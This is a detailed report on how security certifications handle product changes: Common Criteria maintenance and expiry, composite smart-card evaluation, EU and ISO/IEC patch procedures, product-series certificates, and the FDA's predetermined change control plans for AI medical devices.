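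ISC also repeated a large set of tests on Windows and Linux, and all of them passed. It searched a public database for known vulnerabilities in the third-party components it had not updated. It found 83 entries for Apache Tomcat 9, a web server, and four of them concerned the release inside CertAgent. Newer Tomcat releases fixed all four, but ISC kept the old release and argued that CertAgent didn't use the vulnerable features or settings. The search went further than CCDB's maintenance rules require, but ISC made all these judgements itself.

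CCEVS approved the update on March 10, 2025, three days after the date on ISC's impact analysis report. The dates don't show how long the review took, because a certification body may discuss earlier drafts with the developer. The published report also doesn't show what CCEVS checked. It is written largely in ISC's voice, with phrases such as "in our opinion", and CCEVS gives no separate reasons for agreeing.

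The report also compares patch level 0.4 with 0.3, itself a maintained version, but does not systematically compare it with the certified 0.2. Its conclusion that the impact is minor "in the aggregate" covers the six modifications since 0.3. ISC may have considered the earlier changes too, but a reader cannot tell. IPA's guidance would have required a full account of them. CCEVS's later report on the same product, dated December 17, 2025, concerns patch level 0.6 and still cites a 2012 version of the international rules.

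### Who checks the developer?

Maintenance depends on an analysis by the developer, which has the most to gain if the change is judged minor. That verdict lets it avoid most or all of the laboratory's fees and the wait for a new evaluation. CCDB explicitly assumes that certification bodies have "an appropriate level of trust in the developer" and in the evidence it supplies.

The rules leave this analysis to the developer because the developer knows the code and already has the tests. If a laboratory had to examine every patch, customers would wait longer for security fixes or install them without a valid certificate. The rules also put several checks on the developer's analysis.

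Most importantly, the certification body decides whether a changed product keeps its certificate. It can ask for more evidence, and IPA warns developers that it may do so if they make subjective claims such as "it is thought not to have an impact". The body can also require re-evaluation even if the changes look minor, for example because of the time since certification. A developer cannot take its report to a more lenient country, because CCDB's rules allow only the body that handled the original evaluation to accept it.

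For smartcards, the certification body sees more detail, because the Joint Interpretation Library's guidance has the developer supply the source code differences between the two versions. If in doubt, the body can consult the laboratory. IPA asks less of the developer of a product certified at EAL2, who has to describe changes at the level of functions and subsystems but not source code. IPA still expects the developer's analysis to go deeper than the original evaluation did, since even a small edit to a start-up script can disrupt the timing of other functions.

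In these checks, a reviewer can question a poor explanation of a listed change, but is unlikely to notice a change the developer left out or an interaction it overlooked. Source code differences reduce this risk if someone competent reads them. CCDB's rules do not require a laboratory to spot-check versions whose changes were accepted as minor, whereas certifiers of kettles buy them from shops and retest them.

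Outsiders have little chance to catch mistakes either. The full impact analysis report is shared only between the developer and the certification body. The public version must describe the changes and list the affected evidence, but it can omit the developer's reasons for rating the changes minor. CCEVS published those reasons in the CertAgent case, so outsiders can criticise them. Each certification body must also record the reasons for its verdict, but only in its own files. CCDB assumes there is some way to keep verdicts consistent across bodies. In 2021 it named a committee to run any such process but didn't describe how the process would work.

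### New attacks and expiry dates

Common Criteria certificates used to stay valid unless the certification body withdrew them, so a buyer could not tell from a certificate whether the product was still suitable for use. Since June 1, 2019, certificates that countries recognise under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement have expired after five years by default.

The five years are an administrative limit on how long a product stays on the list of certified products, not an estimate of how long it will resist attack. CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021) explains that a certificate is technically valid only at the moment of issue, because nobody can predict how attack methods will develop. Until the expiry date, users have to judge for themselves whether the product is still safe enough. After that, the product moves to an archive and its certificate is no longer valid.

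Countries can set shorter periods. CertAgent's US certificate was valid for two years, until September 3, 2026, while a Spanish certificate beside it in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* is valid for five years.

Maintenance does not postpone the expiry date. Under the 2021 rules it was normally available for two years after certification, though the national scheme could lengthen or shorten this period. Version 3.0, from March 2023, removed the separate limit, and developers can now apply until the original certificate expires. In Japan they must apply at least three months before that date. The change spares developers some re-evaluations, but a product can now go through up to five years of minor changes without any independent test against new attacks. New attacks do not trigger the rule on accumulated changes, which concerns only changes to the product.

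To extend the certificate of an unchanged product, the holder has to request a re-assessment. What happens to the certificate depends on the result of the re-assessment and on whether the holder allows the certification body to publish the report. A positive result means the product still reaches the level of resistance claimed in its Security Target.

| Result | Report published | Report not published |
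|---|---|---|
| Positive | The certificate gets a new period of validity, five years by default | No change |
| Negative | The expiry date stays the same, and the body publishes the level of resistance that the product now reaches | The certificate is no longer valid and moves to the archive |

The rules in the table reward publication. A holder gains no extra time by keeping a good result private, and loses the certificate if it keeps a bad one private. Applicants in Japan also can't wait for a good result before agreeing to publication, because IPA's *Assurance Continuity* says they must choose when they apply and cannot later switch from "no publication" to "publication". Oddly, if a negative result is published, the certificate remains valid even though the product has failed to reach its claimed level. A buyer who doesn't look up the re-assessment report could miss this failure. Holders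 who expect a bad result can also avoid the procedure by not applying.

A new vulnerability may have little effect on a product's certified status, as a US case shows. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025) examined two Ivanti network security products. The laboratory searched public sources for known vulnerabilities in early October 2023 and finished its reports in December. In January 2024 Ivanti began disclosing serious vulnerabilities that attackers were exploiting. The laboratory searched again on February 6 and did limited retesting with Ivanti's patches installed. On February 8 Ivanti disclosed a fifth vulnerability. It released replacement patches that day and on February 14 because the attacks were continuing.

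NIAP certified both products on February 23. Its officials told the Inspector General that they had relied on the laboratory's statement that Ivanti had patched the vulnerabilities, and had not known about the fifth one or the replacement patches. The Inspector General's office informed them in May 2024, but the products were still on the list on July 30, 2025. Officials at the National Security Agency, which oversees NIAP, said that NIAP had no policy allowing it to remove products over newly identified vulnerabilities. NIAP's own quality manual provides for withdrawing a certificate if evidence "conclusively demonstrates" that the product no longer meets the criteria of its evaluation. A new vulnerability may fall short of that standard, because the criteria require a search only for vulnerabilities known at the time.

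NIAP revised its vulnerability policy in May 2025. *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*, by the testing laboratory atsec, describes the new rules. A laboratory must now repeat its vulnerability search within 30 days before NIAP lists a product. This rule might not have revealed Ivanti's fifth vulnerability, because the February 6 search came only 17 days before the listing and still predated the disclosure. The vulnerabilities that mainly prevent a listing can be exploited remotely, affect a component the TOE uses in its evaluated configuration, and have serious effects, such as letting an attacker bypass a login or run code. If the vendor cannot fix one in time, the laboratory submits a plan with deadlines, then applies and tests the fixes, and the product goes into maintenance.

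NIAP will also remove products that their vendors no longer support. To stay on the list, a product needs regular updates, and it is not enough for the vendor to investigate and troubleshoot problems.

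## Products built on components that others certified

The maintenance rules depend on the developer knowing its own code. Many products also contain components from other companies, whose designs the developer may never see. A bank card can combine a chip from one company, an operating system from another and a payment application from a third. Composite evaluation is the Common Criteria method for such products. The laboratory reuses the results for a component that is already certified and concentrates on what the next developer built on it.

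European certification bodies developed composite evaluation for smart cards. One aim was to evaluate a chip or operating system once and then use it for several applications and customers, according to *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices for CC3.1* (2024) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The 2022 edition of Common Criteria adopted the method. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024) explains that it now applies in principle to any product that contains an independently evaluated component.

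### From the chip to the finished card

The method is for products built in layers. Common Criteria assumes that the lower layer works independently of the upper layer, that the upper layer doesn't modify the lower one, and that only the upper layer calls the other layer's functions. Smart cards fit this description well. The bottom layer is a chip, often with a cryptographic library. An operating system such as Java Card runs on the chip, and small applications called applets run on the operating system. Once the chip and operating system are certified together, they can serve as the lower layer for an applet.

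*CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security* (Slegers, 2017) lists what each layer offers the next. The chip offers protection from outside attack, cryptography that doesn't leak secrets, and the "possibility to make secure software", but not secure software itself. Java Card also protects applets from one another.

The people working on the upper layer need to know how far they can rely on these protections. Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2018) specifies what they receive:

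- The Security Target and user guidance go to the developer of the upper layer, its laboratory and its certification body.
- The certification report goes to everyone involved.
- A special report, here called the composition report, goes only to the laboratory and the certification body. It describes the attacks that the first laboratory considered, the penetration tests it ran, and how well the lower layer's defences worked.

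The composition report is a shortened version of the first laboratory's full technical report, which contains trade secrets. The developer of the lower layer controls who receives it. In the EU's Common Criteria scheme, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) requires the first laboratory to share the relevant information with the second.

The chip's certificate does not cover the whole card, because software has to configure and activate many of the chip's protections. A developer can leave one switched off or use it wrongly. Common Criteria therefore states that building on a certified component gives no formal assurance about how the components interact, or about vulnerabilities that arise from combining them. Even if the applet already has its own certificate, the laboratory has to carry out the checks specific to the combination:

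1. It compares the two Security Targets for conflicts. The applet's developer supplies a statement of compatibility, which identifies the chip's security functions that the card uses. If the card's Security Target claims RSA encryption with 2,048-bit keys, for example, the chip's evaluation must cover keys of that length. The applet may not rely on any chip function outside the chip's evaluated boundary.
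2. It checks that the applet follows the chip's user guidance. If the developer departed from a requirement, it has to explain why the card is still secure.
3. It confirms that the company assembling the card used the certified version of the chip, the evaluated version of the applet and the prescribed settings.
4. It tests the finished card and tries to break into it. It doesn't have to repeat the functional tests of the chip.

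The card's assurance level normally can't exceed the chip's. If a card also holds applications outside the evaluated boundary, the laboratory has to establish that they can't interfere with the evaluated ones.

### The ACO class

Common Criteria has a separate class of requirements for composition, called ACO. It applies to two layers that have already been evaluated separately, and the laboratory mainly examines how they interact. ACO gives one of three composed assurance packages, CAP-A to CAP-C, which are not comparable with the ordinary assurance levels. Composite evaluation gives the whole card an ordinary level, so a buyer can compare it with a card evaluated in one piece.

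ACO requires less from the lower layer's developer, who need not take part at all for CAP-A. But the laboratory then has less design information, so even CAP-C covers only attackers of "enhanced-basic" ability, though the separate components may have withstood much stronger attacks. Payment and signature cards need resistance to attackers of "high" ability, so the Joint Interpretation Library considers ACO unsuitable for smart cards. Common Criteria describes composite evaluation as "already widely applied in the industry" but does not describe ACO that way.

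### When a lower layer changes, ages or fails

If the chip changes, the body that certified it decides how the change affects the chip, and the card's certification body then uses that decision to assess the card. According to the examples in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity*, moving almost the same software to another chip in the same family is usually a major change, but a laboratory's experience with similar products may make new penetration tests unnecessary.

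A chip can become easier to attack even if nobody changes it. A new composite certificate therefore requires a valid certificate for the lower layer and a recent composition report. The report must be no more than 18 months old when the second laboratory submits its penetration test results for the whole product. If the product has a chain of several layers, this limit applies to the oldest composition report.

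Suppose the chip's composition report dates from January 2024 and the operating system's from January 2025. A laboratory submits its results for an applet in October 2025. The operating system's report is nine months old, but the chip's is 21 months old, which is over the 18-month limit, so the card's certification body will ask for a reassessment of the chip. The chip's laboratory can do this work, or the chip's certification body may be able to confirm that the old results still hold. If attack methods have improved greatly, the card's certification body can ask for a reassessment before the 18 months are over. Slegers names dependencies between projects as the drawback of composition, and a delay in the applet project can create work for the chip maker.

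A laboratory that finds a flaw in the chip while testing the card reports it to the card's certification body, which raises it with the chip's certification body. Under the European Commission's regulation, the holder of the chip's certificate must inform the holders of dependent certificates about a potential vulnerability, wherever it was found, and those holders must analyse how it affects their own products. A card that never uses the faulty function may be unaffected. If the chip's maker cannot fix an exploitable flaw, the certification body must withdraw the chip's certificate.

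### How many certificates depend on others

Common Criteria has no explicit register of which certified products depend on others. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) reconstructed these dependencies in *Chain of trust* from public documents on 5,394 certified products, using data from November 1, 2023. They searched each product's certification report and Security Target for the identifiers of other certificates and found 2,712 references.

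Some references only mention an older version of the same product, so two of the researchers read the documents behind 400 references and labeled each one as a reused component or a predecessor. They agreed in 94% of cases. They trained a classifier on half of these examples, using mainly the sentences around each identifier, and tested it on the other half. They estimate that it mislabels about 10% of references, which makes it accurate enough to show overall trends but not to judge a single product.

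About 24% of all products reused a certified component. The share was 62% among smart cards, 12% among related devices such as those for digital signatures, and 3% (69 products) among everything else. ACO is probably rare, since it doesn't suit smart cards and few other products reuse certified components. The average smart card relied, directly or indirectly, on nearly two other certified products.

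Much of this reliance is on a few chips. The ten products that others relied on most were all chips, often with cryptographic libraries, and 23% of the smart cards with valid certificates depended on them. The paper's abstract says at least 10% of the whole ecosystem depends on a dozen components, but its detailed figures support this only for smart cards. The top ten influenced 196 other products, less than 4% of the total.

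The chip with the most dependent products, 77, was made by Infineon. It contained a version of Infineon's library with the ROCA flaw, which made it practical for attackers to compute some RSA private keys. To estimate how far such a flaw might spread, the researchers examined clusters of at least ten connected products by hand. In 69% of the references they checked, the referring product contained the whole component. They left out the largest cluster, with 707 products, because it was too big to check by hand, so the estimate does not cover the most heavily connected part of the network.

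Fewer products relied on archived certificates than the raw data suggested. Forty products seemed to use a component whose certificate had been archived before the product received its own. Seventeen of these cases came from wrong dates on the Common Criteria portal, and others were classification errors or components archived only months earlier. The clearest remaining case was a network connector called KoCoBox MED+. Eight of its certificates referred to an archived smart card, and the latest was issued almost three years after the card was archived. The researchers could not tell whether the documents were out of date or the certifiers had overlooked the problem.

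A component's certificate is more often archived after other products have been built on the component. The researchers followed 268 products whose certificates were archived while other products still relied on them. On average, active products continued to depend on them for more than a year. The Joint Interpretation Library's 2018 rules link the validity of a card's certificate to that of its chip, but the two certificates evidently do not always end at the same time.

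Janovsky and colleagues also checked the age of the certificates that smart cards built on. The lower certificate was more than 18 months old in 1% of Dutch cases, 19% of French cases and 23% of German cases. In France the figure fell to 4% for products certified since 2020. The researchers treat the older certificates as violations of a rule requiring the oldest certificate in a chain to be re-evaluated every 18 months. The Joint Interpretation Library's rule is narrower, because it limits the age of the composition report and applies only when a laboratory reuses that report. A chip with an old certificate may also have been reassessed recently, and the researchers acknowledge that some reassessments are not public. The percentages are therefore better evidence of differences between countries than of broken rules.

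### When sound components are unsafe together

Smart cards have few layers, and the interfaces between them stay stable long enough for a laboratory to finish its evaluation. The chip's supplier is known, and the laboratories can share their findings. These conditions matter because some attacks combine a weakness in the chip with an assumption in the software.

Programmers normally assume that a processor carries out their instructions correctly. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2018) reviews ways to break this assumption. An attacker can make an instruction give the wrong result by briefly lowering the chip's supply voltage, shortening a clock cycle or aiming a laser at the chip. If that instruction is part of a security check, the attacker may get past the check even though the program has no bug.

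Suppose an applet compares the PIN once and unlocks the card if it matches. It never accepts a wrong PIN while the chip is working normally. But the chip's guidance is to repeat such comparisons, because a well-timed disturbance can corrupt one of them. The chip is secure when software follows this guidance, but this applet doesn't, so a thief with the right equipment may be able to unlock the card with a wrong PIN.

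Composite evaluation should catch this. The guidance has to make clear which attack each requirement protects against, and the laboratory checks the applet against the guidance. The composition report describes the attack in enough detail for the laboratory to try it on the finished card. If the cause of a weakness is unclear, the laboratory can ask for open samples, which are chips it can load with its own test software.

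Without the composition report, the second laboratory would have to rediscover the attack. If it didn't know the supplier, or the supplier refused to cooperate, the laboratory would get neither the report nor the samples. If the chip changed, repeating the comparison might no longer be enough. Each further layer adds more guidance to follow and another report that can go out of date. Even when all four conditions hold, an attack that the chip's laboratory never considered will be found only if the second laboratory thinks of it.

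Composed products are harder to evaluate when their components influence each other. Common Criteria gives the example of an application that uses a separate directory server. The two may control access to different kinds of objects, or one may wrongly assume that the other protects the data it receives. The standard also describes components embedded in one program without separation, as agent skills often are. It provides no specific evaluation technique for either arrangement.

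Industry nevertheless wants to use composition more widely. ECSO's *European Cyber Security Certification* (2020), from an association of European companies, research centres and public bodies, argues that cloud systems, connected factories and cars are now too complex to certify as a whole except by assembling certified components. It proposes combining certificates from different schemes and illustrates its guidelines with a generic connected device. Three years later, Janovsky and colleagues' data showed little sign of wider use. Operating systems, which contain far more code than smart cards, still seldom relied on certified components.

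## Certifying the update procedure and product families

A developer that builds on certified components still has to fix flaws in its own code. When it releases a security patch, its customers have to choose between the certified version, which has a flaw that attackers may already know how to use, and the patched version, which no laboratory has examined and in which the fix may have broken something else. ISO/IEC describes this dilemma in TS 9569, a technical specification on patch management published in November 2023, but leaves users to assess the risk. It advises those who stay with the certified version to add other protections against the flaw. BSI (2023), the German certification body, tells customers to install certified updates where they exist. Where they don't, it tells customers to ask the maker to recertify the product and to decide in the meantime whether to install the uncertified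 patch.

The dilemma arises because evaluations are slow and releases are frequent. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) surveyed makers and users of IT products between September and December 2021. Of the roughly 60 respondents who answered the questions about barriers to Common Criteria, about 61% agreed that evaluation takes too long compared with a product's life cycle. One complained that the approval covers a single release, "which is years old by the time certification is obtained". A telecommunications equipment company wrote that monthly releases of cloud software don't fit the certification timetable. The paper puts the average certification at six months to a year, so a product released monthly would go through six to twelve releases before its first certificate arrived.

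The survey shows that the complaint was common in 2021, but not how many customers run products outside their certificates. The researchers recruited partly through a Common Criteria conference and user forum, and about 61% of participants' organizations operated in Australia. Respondents also rated ready-made statements about barriers, which may have encouraged them to agree. However, a similar majority rejected the statement that certification adds no benefit to their products, so they weren't simply hostile to it. ISO/IEC reports that developers have mostly avoided recertifying patched versions because of cost and delay, but this reflects the experience of the specialists who wrote the specification rather than a count.

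### The EU's patch procedure

Under the ordinary maintenance rules, a certificate doesn't cover a changed version until the certification body has accepted the developer's analysis. The EU's Common Criteria scheme (EUCC) also lets a developer have its patch procedure assessed together with the product, under Annex IV of the European Commission's Regulation 2024/482. The developer may then release certain patches first and report them within days.

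The procedure must describe how the company develops and releases patches and the technical mechanism the product uses to install them. It must also include evaluation activities that show whether the mechanism works. During certification, the laboratory checks that the company built the mechanism as described and that it performs as claimed. It also checks that the target of evaluation (TOE) is separate enough from the rest of the product that changes elsewhere don't affect its security. The certification body publishes the outcome in the certification report, so buyers can see whether a product has an approved procedure.

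Three kinds of patch qualify:

| What the patch concerns | What the certificate holder does within five working days | What the certification body does |
|---|---|---|
| Functions outside the TOE | Reports the patch to the certification body | Leaves the certificate unchanged |
| A minor change determined in advance | Submits the patch to the laboratory for review | Acts on issuing a new version of the certificate and updates the certification report |
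| A confirmed vulnerability with critical effects on security | Submits the patch to the laboratory for re-evaluation, and may deploy it in parallel | Starts its certification work once the laboratory has informed it |

Suppose a company makes a gateway that staff use to reach the office network from home, and the gateway's certificate includes a patch procedure. The company learns that anyone can log in without a password. It writes a fix, runs the tests the procedure requires, signs the patch and offers it to customers. Within five working days it also sends the patch to the laboratory, but customers don't have to wait for the result.

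This removes the delay for the most dangerous flaws. However, the annex permits deployment of the patched gateway during the re-evaluation without stating that the certificate covers it during that time, so a customer whose contract requires a certified product might still hesitate. The annex also doesn't specify when the five days begin, though they presumably run from when the holder applies the patch.

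The annex also does not define a minor change "determined in advance". A new list of time zones might qualify if the company had described such updates during certification. The idea resembles the FDA's change plans, but the annex has no rules on how precisely the company must describe the changes.

If a patch makes a major change to the TOE to fix a newly found vulnerability without critical effects, the annex requires the holder to go back through the ordinary review of the certificate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amends the scheme, makes this more likely because its introductory text lists a change to the TOE that resolves an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. CertAgent's scripting fix, which the US scheme accepted as minor, might therefore count as major in the EU if an attacker could have exploited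 the flaw. Reserving the fast route for critical flaws makes sense because customers lose less by waiting when a flaw is milder, but for moderate flaws they still have to choose between the certified version and the patched one.

### What ISO/IEC TS 9569 adds

The annex specifies what a patch procedure must cover but gives a laboratory little help in judging the procedure's quality. TS 9569 makes patch management an assurance requirement, called ALC_PAM, which a developer can include in its Security Target alongside the usual ones. ISO/IEC's *1st DTS 9569 Patch Management* (2022), a draft of the specification, gives the details.

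The developer has to document how it decides to release a patch, how it tests the patch, how it tells users about it and how it records its decisions. It also has to publish how long it will support the product and keep releasing patches for that period. For each patch, it updates the evidence used in the original evaluation, such as design documents and test results. This should shorten a later re-evaluation, because the developer won't have to reconstruct two years of changes from memory.

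Each patch also needs a security relevance report. The draft's template has a row for every flaw or issue, with columns for a description, possible mitigations, the related product change and the security impact. The impact might be "security bug-fix", "functional correction" or "new feature". For the gateway, one row would describe the login flaw, list blocking outside connections until customers install the patch as a possible mitigation, identify the changed code and classify the change as a security fix. The template is optional in the published version.

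The developer can use the report to decide what happens next. In one of the draft's examples, the developer's own quality team tests a patch if none of its changes requires an update to the design evidence. If any change to the security functions requires such an update, the developer starts a re-evaluation immediately. This rule is simpler than classifying a change as minor or major, but the developer still applies it to its own work.

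The laboratory must read the company's documents and check that the company follows them. It looks at records of past decisions and tests, and at how the company protects the cryptographic keys used to sign its patches. It also installs a test patch. A new product has no patch history, so the company can instead offer evidence from a comparable product or carry out a dry run. A dry run shows that staff can follow the steps, but not that they will do so when a serious flaw becomes public and customers want an immediate fix.

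An update mechanism is a target for attack, since whoever controls it can replace the product's code. The draft's sample requirements cover attackers who block updates, forge a patch or make the product load one without authorization. The product should install a patch completely or not at all, and change its version identification in the same step. It must still be secure after a failed update. These protections establish where a patch came from and that it arrived intact, but a signed patch can still contain a mistake.

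ISO/IEC acknowledges that the new requirements don't include testing the patched product. Confidence in that product comes from examining the original product and the company's procedures. That examination is reasonable evidence that the company will handle its next patch competently, but it is weaker evidence than a test of the patch.

The national scheme determines how much a developer gains from the evidence. The ISO/IEC draft lists nine options for certification authorities, from a faster queue to accepting security updates by default. Authorities can also suspend the certificates of developers who break the rules. The draft doesn't prescribe any of these options, so authorities in different countries may treat products that meet the same requirement differently.

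### One certificate for a product series

A product series is a set of products from one applicant that share a functional basis and address the same security needs, but may differ in design, hardware, firmware or software. A typical example is a firewall that comes as a small desktop box and as a larger machine for a server room. Evaluating each model from scratch would repeat most of the work.

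The Common Criteria method for series goes back to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Evaluation methodology for product series* (2017). STQC's *Guidance for Evaluation methodology for product series* (2023), from the Indian certification body, adapts it as follows:

1. The developer chooses a reference product that represents the series. If no single product does, it chooses several or narrows the series.
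2. It writes a differential analysis report on what the products share, how they differ and how the differences may affect the claims in the Security Target. The contents closely resemble those of an impact analysis report.
3. It explains which test results from the reference product also hold for the others.
4. The laboratory evaluates the reference product in full.
5. For the other products, the laboratory checks that the differential analysis is complete and correct, and that the parts responsible for security have been tested separately wherever they may differ. It attempts to break into another model if the analysis or earlier results suggest that the model may behave differently.
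6. The certification body issues one certificate for the whole series.

The developer argues for reusing results, but the laboratory can decide which products to test. The developer has to supply the whole series, and the laboratory can ask for any product in it at any time. The certification body can also reject the choice of reference product and demand more tests. The sponsor may then withdraw the other models and certify only the reference product.

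These checks are stronger than those on an ordinary maintenance report. They are practical because all the variants exist during the evaluation, so the laboratory can settle a doubt about the desktop box by running one.

### The amendments of December 2025

The European Commission's amending regulation took effect on December 29, 2025. It defined the term "product series" and allowed certification bodies to certify a series. Each body decides case by case whether a set of products qualifies. ENISA's *EUCC guidelines* (2025) on evaluating a series had already appeared in July.

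The amendments also changed what happens to certificates over time:

- The scheme now has its own definitions of minor and major changes, in line with the international rules.
- When the certification body confirms that a change is minor, it no longer issues a new certificate. It adds a maintenance report to the original certification report instead.
- If a developer changes its development environment or adds requirements for handling flaws, the certification body can ask the laboratory to evaluate only the affected measures before deciding whether the change is minor.
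- If a product fails a re-assessment, the certification body should withdraw the certificate, and may issue a new one with a different scope. The international rules can let a failed product keep its certificate.

The Commission did not amend the section on patch procedures, which still refers to a new version of the certificate for minor changes determined in advance. Read literally, the section means that a holder that planned a minor change could receive a new version of its certificate, while one that reported the same change through ordinary maintenance would not. But the section only requires the certification body to take "the appropriate action", so the body could probably avoid the extra paperwork.

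### A bundled feature and an unlisted variant

The patch procedure certifies a way of changing a product, so it can apply to versions that don't exist yet. Series certification covers a closed set of products, each supported by evidence. Two difficult cases show that neither can replace the other.

Suppose the company that fixes the gateway's login flaw adds a file-sharing feature in the same patch. The ISO/IEC draft notes that most vendors combine security fixes with other changes unless a flaw is serious enough for a separate release. It allows a fast-track certification only if the patch contains nothing but security fixes. Otherwise someone has to identify every change and review its impact. The security relevance report helps with this because the company would have to list file sharing as a new feature.

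The EU's annex has no explicit rule for mixed patches. Because the gateway patch does relate to a critical vulnerability, a company might argue that it can deploy the whole bundle while the laboratory works. Customers would then be running a new feature that no evaluator had seen, under a rule meant for emergencies. Under the safer reading, every change in the patch has to qualify, so the company should release the login fix immediately and send the file-sharing feature through the ordinary process, which means preparing two releases.

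A patch turns every model in a series into a version that the series certificate doesn't list, so the holder has to use maintenance, re-evaluation or a patch procedure. The certificate does help if another listed model already has a feature the customer wants. For example, a customer who replaces a basic gateway with a listed model that has file sharing still has a certified product.

Suppose a firewall series consists of a desktop model with a wireless module and a server-room model without one, and a customer asks for the server-room model with the module. The laboratory has tested both parts, but not together. STQC's method requires the Security Target to identify every product in the series, so the certificate does not cover the new combination. Listing all combinations in advance quickly becomes impractical. If customers could include or leave out each of ten modules, there would be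 1,024 possible products. The laboratory could test a sample, but the developer would still have to identify each product and account for the differences.

A patch procedure doesn't automatically cover the new combination either. TS 9569 defines a patch as code added to the original product, so a different machine doesn't count as one. The requirements also bind only the developer. If a customer installs another company's extension, the developer has made no release decision, run no tests and written no security relevance report, so the approved procedure doesn't apply.

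### Use so far

The clearest evidence of ALC_PAM in use comes from Germany, under the national scheme that preceded the EUCC. BSI (2021) certified genugate 10.0, a firewall from the company genua, at EAL4 with ALC_PAM among the additional requirements. ISO/IEC did not publish TS 9569 until more than two years later, so the product's Security Target documents the method the laboratory used. Bundesdruckerei's *Unique Worldwide*, a press release from genua's corporate group, calls genugate the only firewall in the world with patch management certified by BSI.

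The firewall's certificate dates from June 2021. In September 2023, BSI (2023) extended it to patch level 14 in what it calls a fast-track process. The update bundled security patches and minor functional changes with support for new, previously unlisted hardware variants. The laboratory repeated a sample of the earlier tests, ran new or changed ones, included the new hardware in its testing, and tried again to break into the firewall. The firewall can run on other machines, but BSI notes that the evaluation concentrated on the latest listed versions.

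On the "fast track," BSI's decision came nearly four months after the developer's reports, which are dated June 2, 2023. That is faster than the six months to a year that Sun and colleagues give for an average certification, but slow for a customer waiting for a security fix.

In November 2023, BSI used the same process for genuscreen 8.0, another security product from genua. This updated the certified version of the main component from patch level 11 to 15, seven months after the original certificate. BSI's decision applies to level 15, so it doesn't cover customers who installed one of the levels in between on its release. In both cases, the approved procedure made it easier to recertify a batch of updates, but it didn't bring every patch under the certificate on the day it was released.

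These cases can't show whether a good procedure is enough by itself, because the laboratory also tested the updated products. To find out, someone would have to independently test patches after companies had released them under an approved procedure. Two updates from one company are also little evidence of how the method would work for a developer with less Common Criteria experience.

There are signs of preparation for patch management under the EUCC. In December 2025, Combitech, a Swedish certification body, added TS 9569 to its scheme document as a recommended source of patch management requirements (Combitech, 2026). This doesn't show that any product has used the annex's patch route.

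The Joint Interpretation Library's 2017 method, the Indian guidance and the EU's amendments show that authorities have adopted the idea of certifying a product series, but not how many series they have certified. Some certificates covered several variants of a product before these documents existed. Microsoft's 2002 certificate covered three editions of Windows 2000, and BSI's certificate for genugate covers several sizes of machine. Counting only certificates that use the term "product series" would therefore understate how often one certificate covers a family of products.

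## The predetermined change control plan for medical devices

Even on BSI's fast track, genua waited nearly four months for a decision on a firewall update it had already written. Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), FDA decides on a change before the maker makes it, by reviewing the planned change and its tests along with the device.

### The ordinary rule for changes

A plan is useful only for changes that would otherwise need a new marketing submission. Which changes need one depends on how the device reached the market. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the maker of a device cleared through a 510(k) has to file a new one for either of these:

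- a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", such as a significant change in design, material, energy source or manufacturing process
- a major change in the device's intended use, which is its general purpose

The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk class. The maker must file a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect isn't significant, unless an exception applies.

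For other changes, the maker only has to document what it did, though a maker with premarket approval must also report them to FDA periodically. The documentation is part of the maker's quality system, its procedures for designing, producing and correcting devices. On February 2, 2026, FDA replaced most of its detailed requirements for quality systems with the international standard ISO 13485, which it considers substantially similar.

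Suppose a company sells software that checks chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung and moves suspicious images to the front of the radiologist's queue. If the company corrects a spelling mistake on the settings page, it documents the correction and releases it. If it retrains the model on new X-rays, the software may miss cases that the old version caught. That could significantly affect safety, so the company files a new 510(k) and waits. If it wants to retrain again six months later, it has to file again.

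The device maker initially decides whether a change is significant enough to require a new authorization. If it judges the change insignificant, it can release it at once, but if that judgement is wrong, it is selling a device without a required authorization. Under Common Criteria maintenance, by contrast, the certification body must accept the developer's analysis before the certificate covers the new version.

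### From a discussion paper to section 515C

FDA first described the PCCP in an April 2019 discussion paper, as a way to let makers of AI devices improve their models without a new submission each time. It asked the public 18 questions about the idea. In 2020 it held a workshop on AI in radiology and a meeting with patients. In January 2021 it committed to developing the framework in an action plan, and that October it held a workshop on transparency.

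Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis on December 29, 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under it, a maker doesn't need a supplement or a new 510(k) for a change that is consistent with a plan FDA has approved or cleared. FDA may require a plan to include performance requirements for the changes, labeling that keeps the device safe to use as it changes, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. In FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), an official said that section 515C applies to every type of device and that including a plan is optional.

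Section 515C covers premarket approval and 510(k) clearance. FDA also accepts plans for novel devices on the De Novo route, under a different section of the Act. It expects to write special controls for those devices, and these controls may include requirements for the plan.

The statute also restricts other makers. A 510(k) applicant compares its device with an older one, and if the older device has changed under a plan, the applicant must use the version FDA authorized before those changes. If the X-ray company has retrained its model three times, a competitor must compare its product with the original model. The competitor can use a retrained version only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission. This is sensible because FDA has seen test results for the original but only a plan for the later versions.

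FDA issued draft guidance on change control plans for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version on December 4, 2024. Baumhardt (2025) writes in *Small Change* that the two versions differ little and that the most noteworthy difference is the broader title, which refers to AI in general, where the draft covered only machine learning. FDA also added a section on version control (Al-Faruque, 2024, *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*).

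FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on August 18, 2025. FDA's summary describes the same three-part plan and purpose. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists other contents that also appear in the 2024 text, including labeling obligations, a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new submission, and example scenarios. The recommendations in both versions bind device makers only where they restate a law or regulation.

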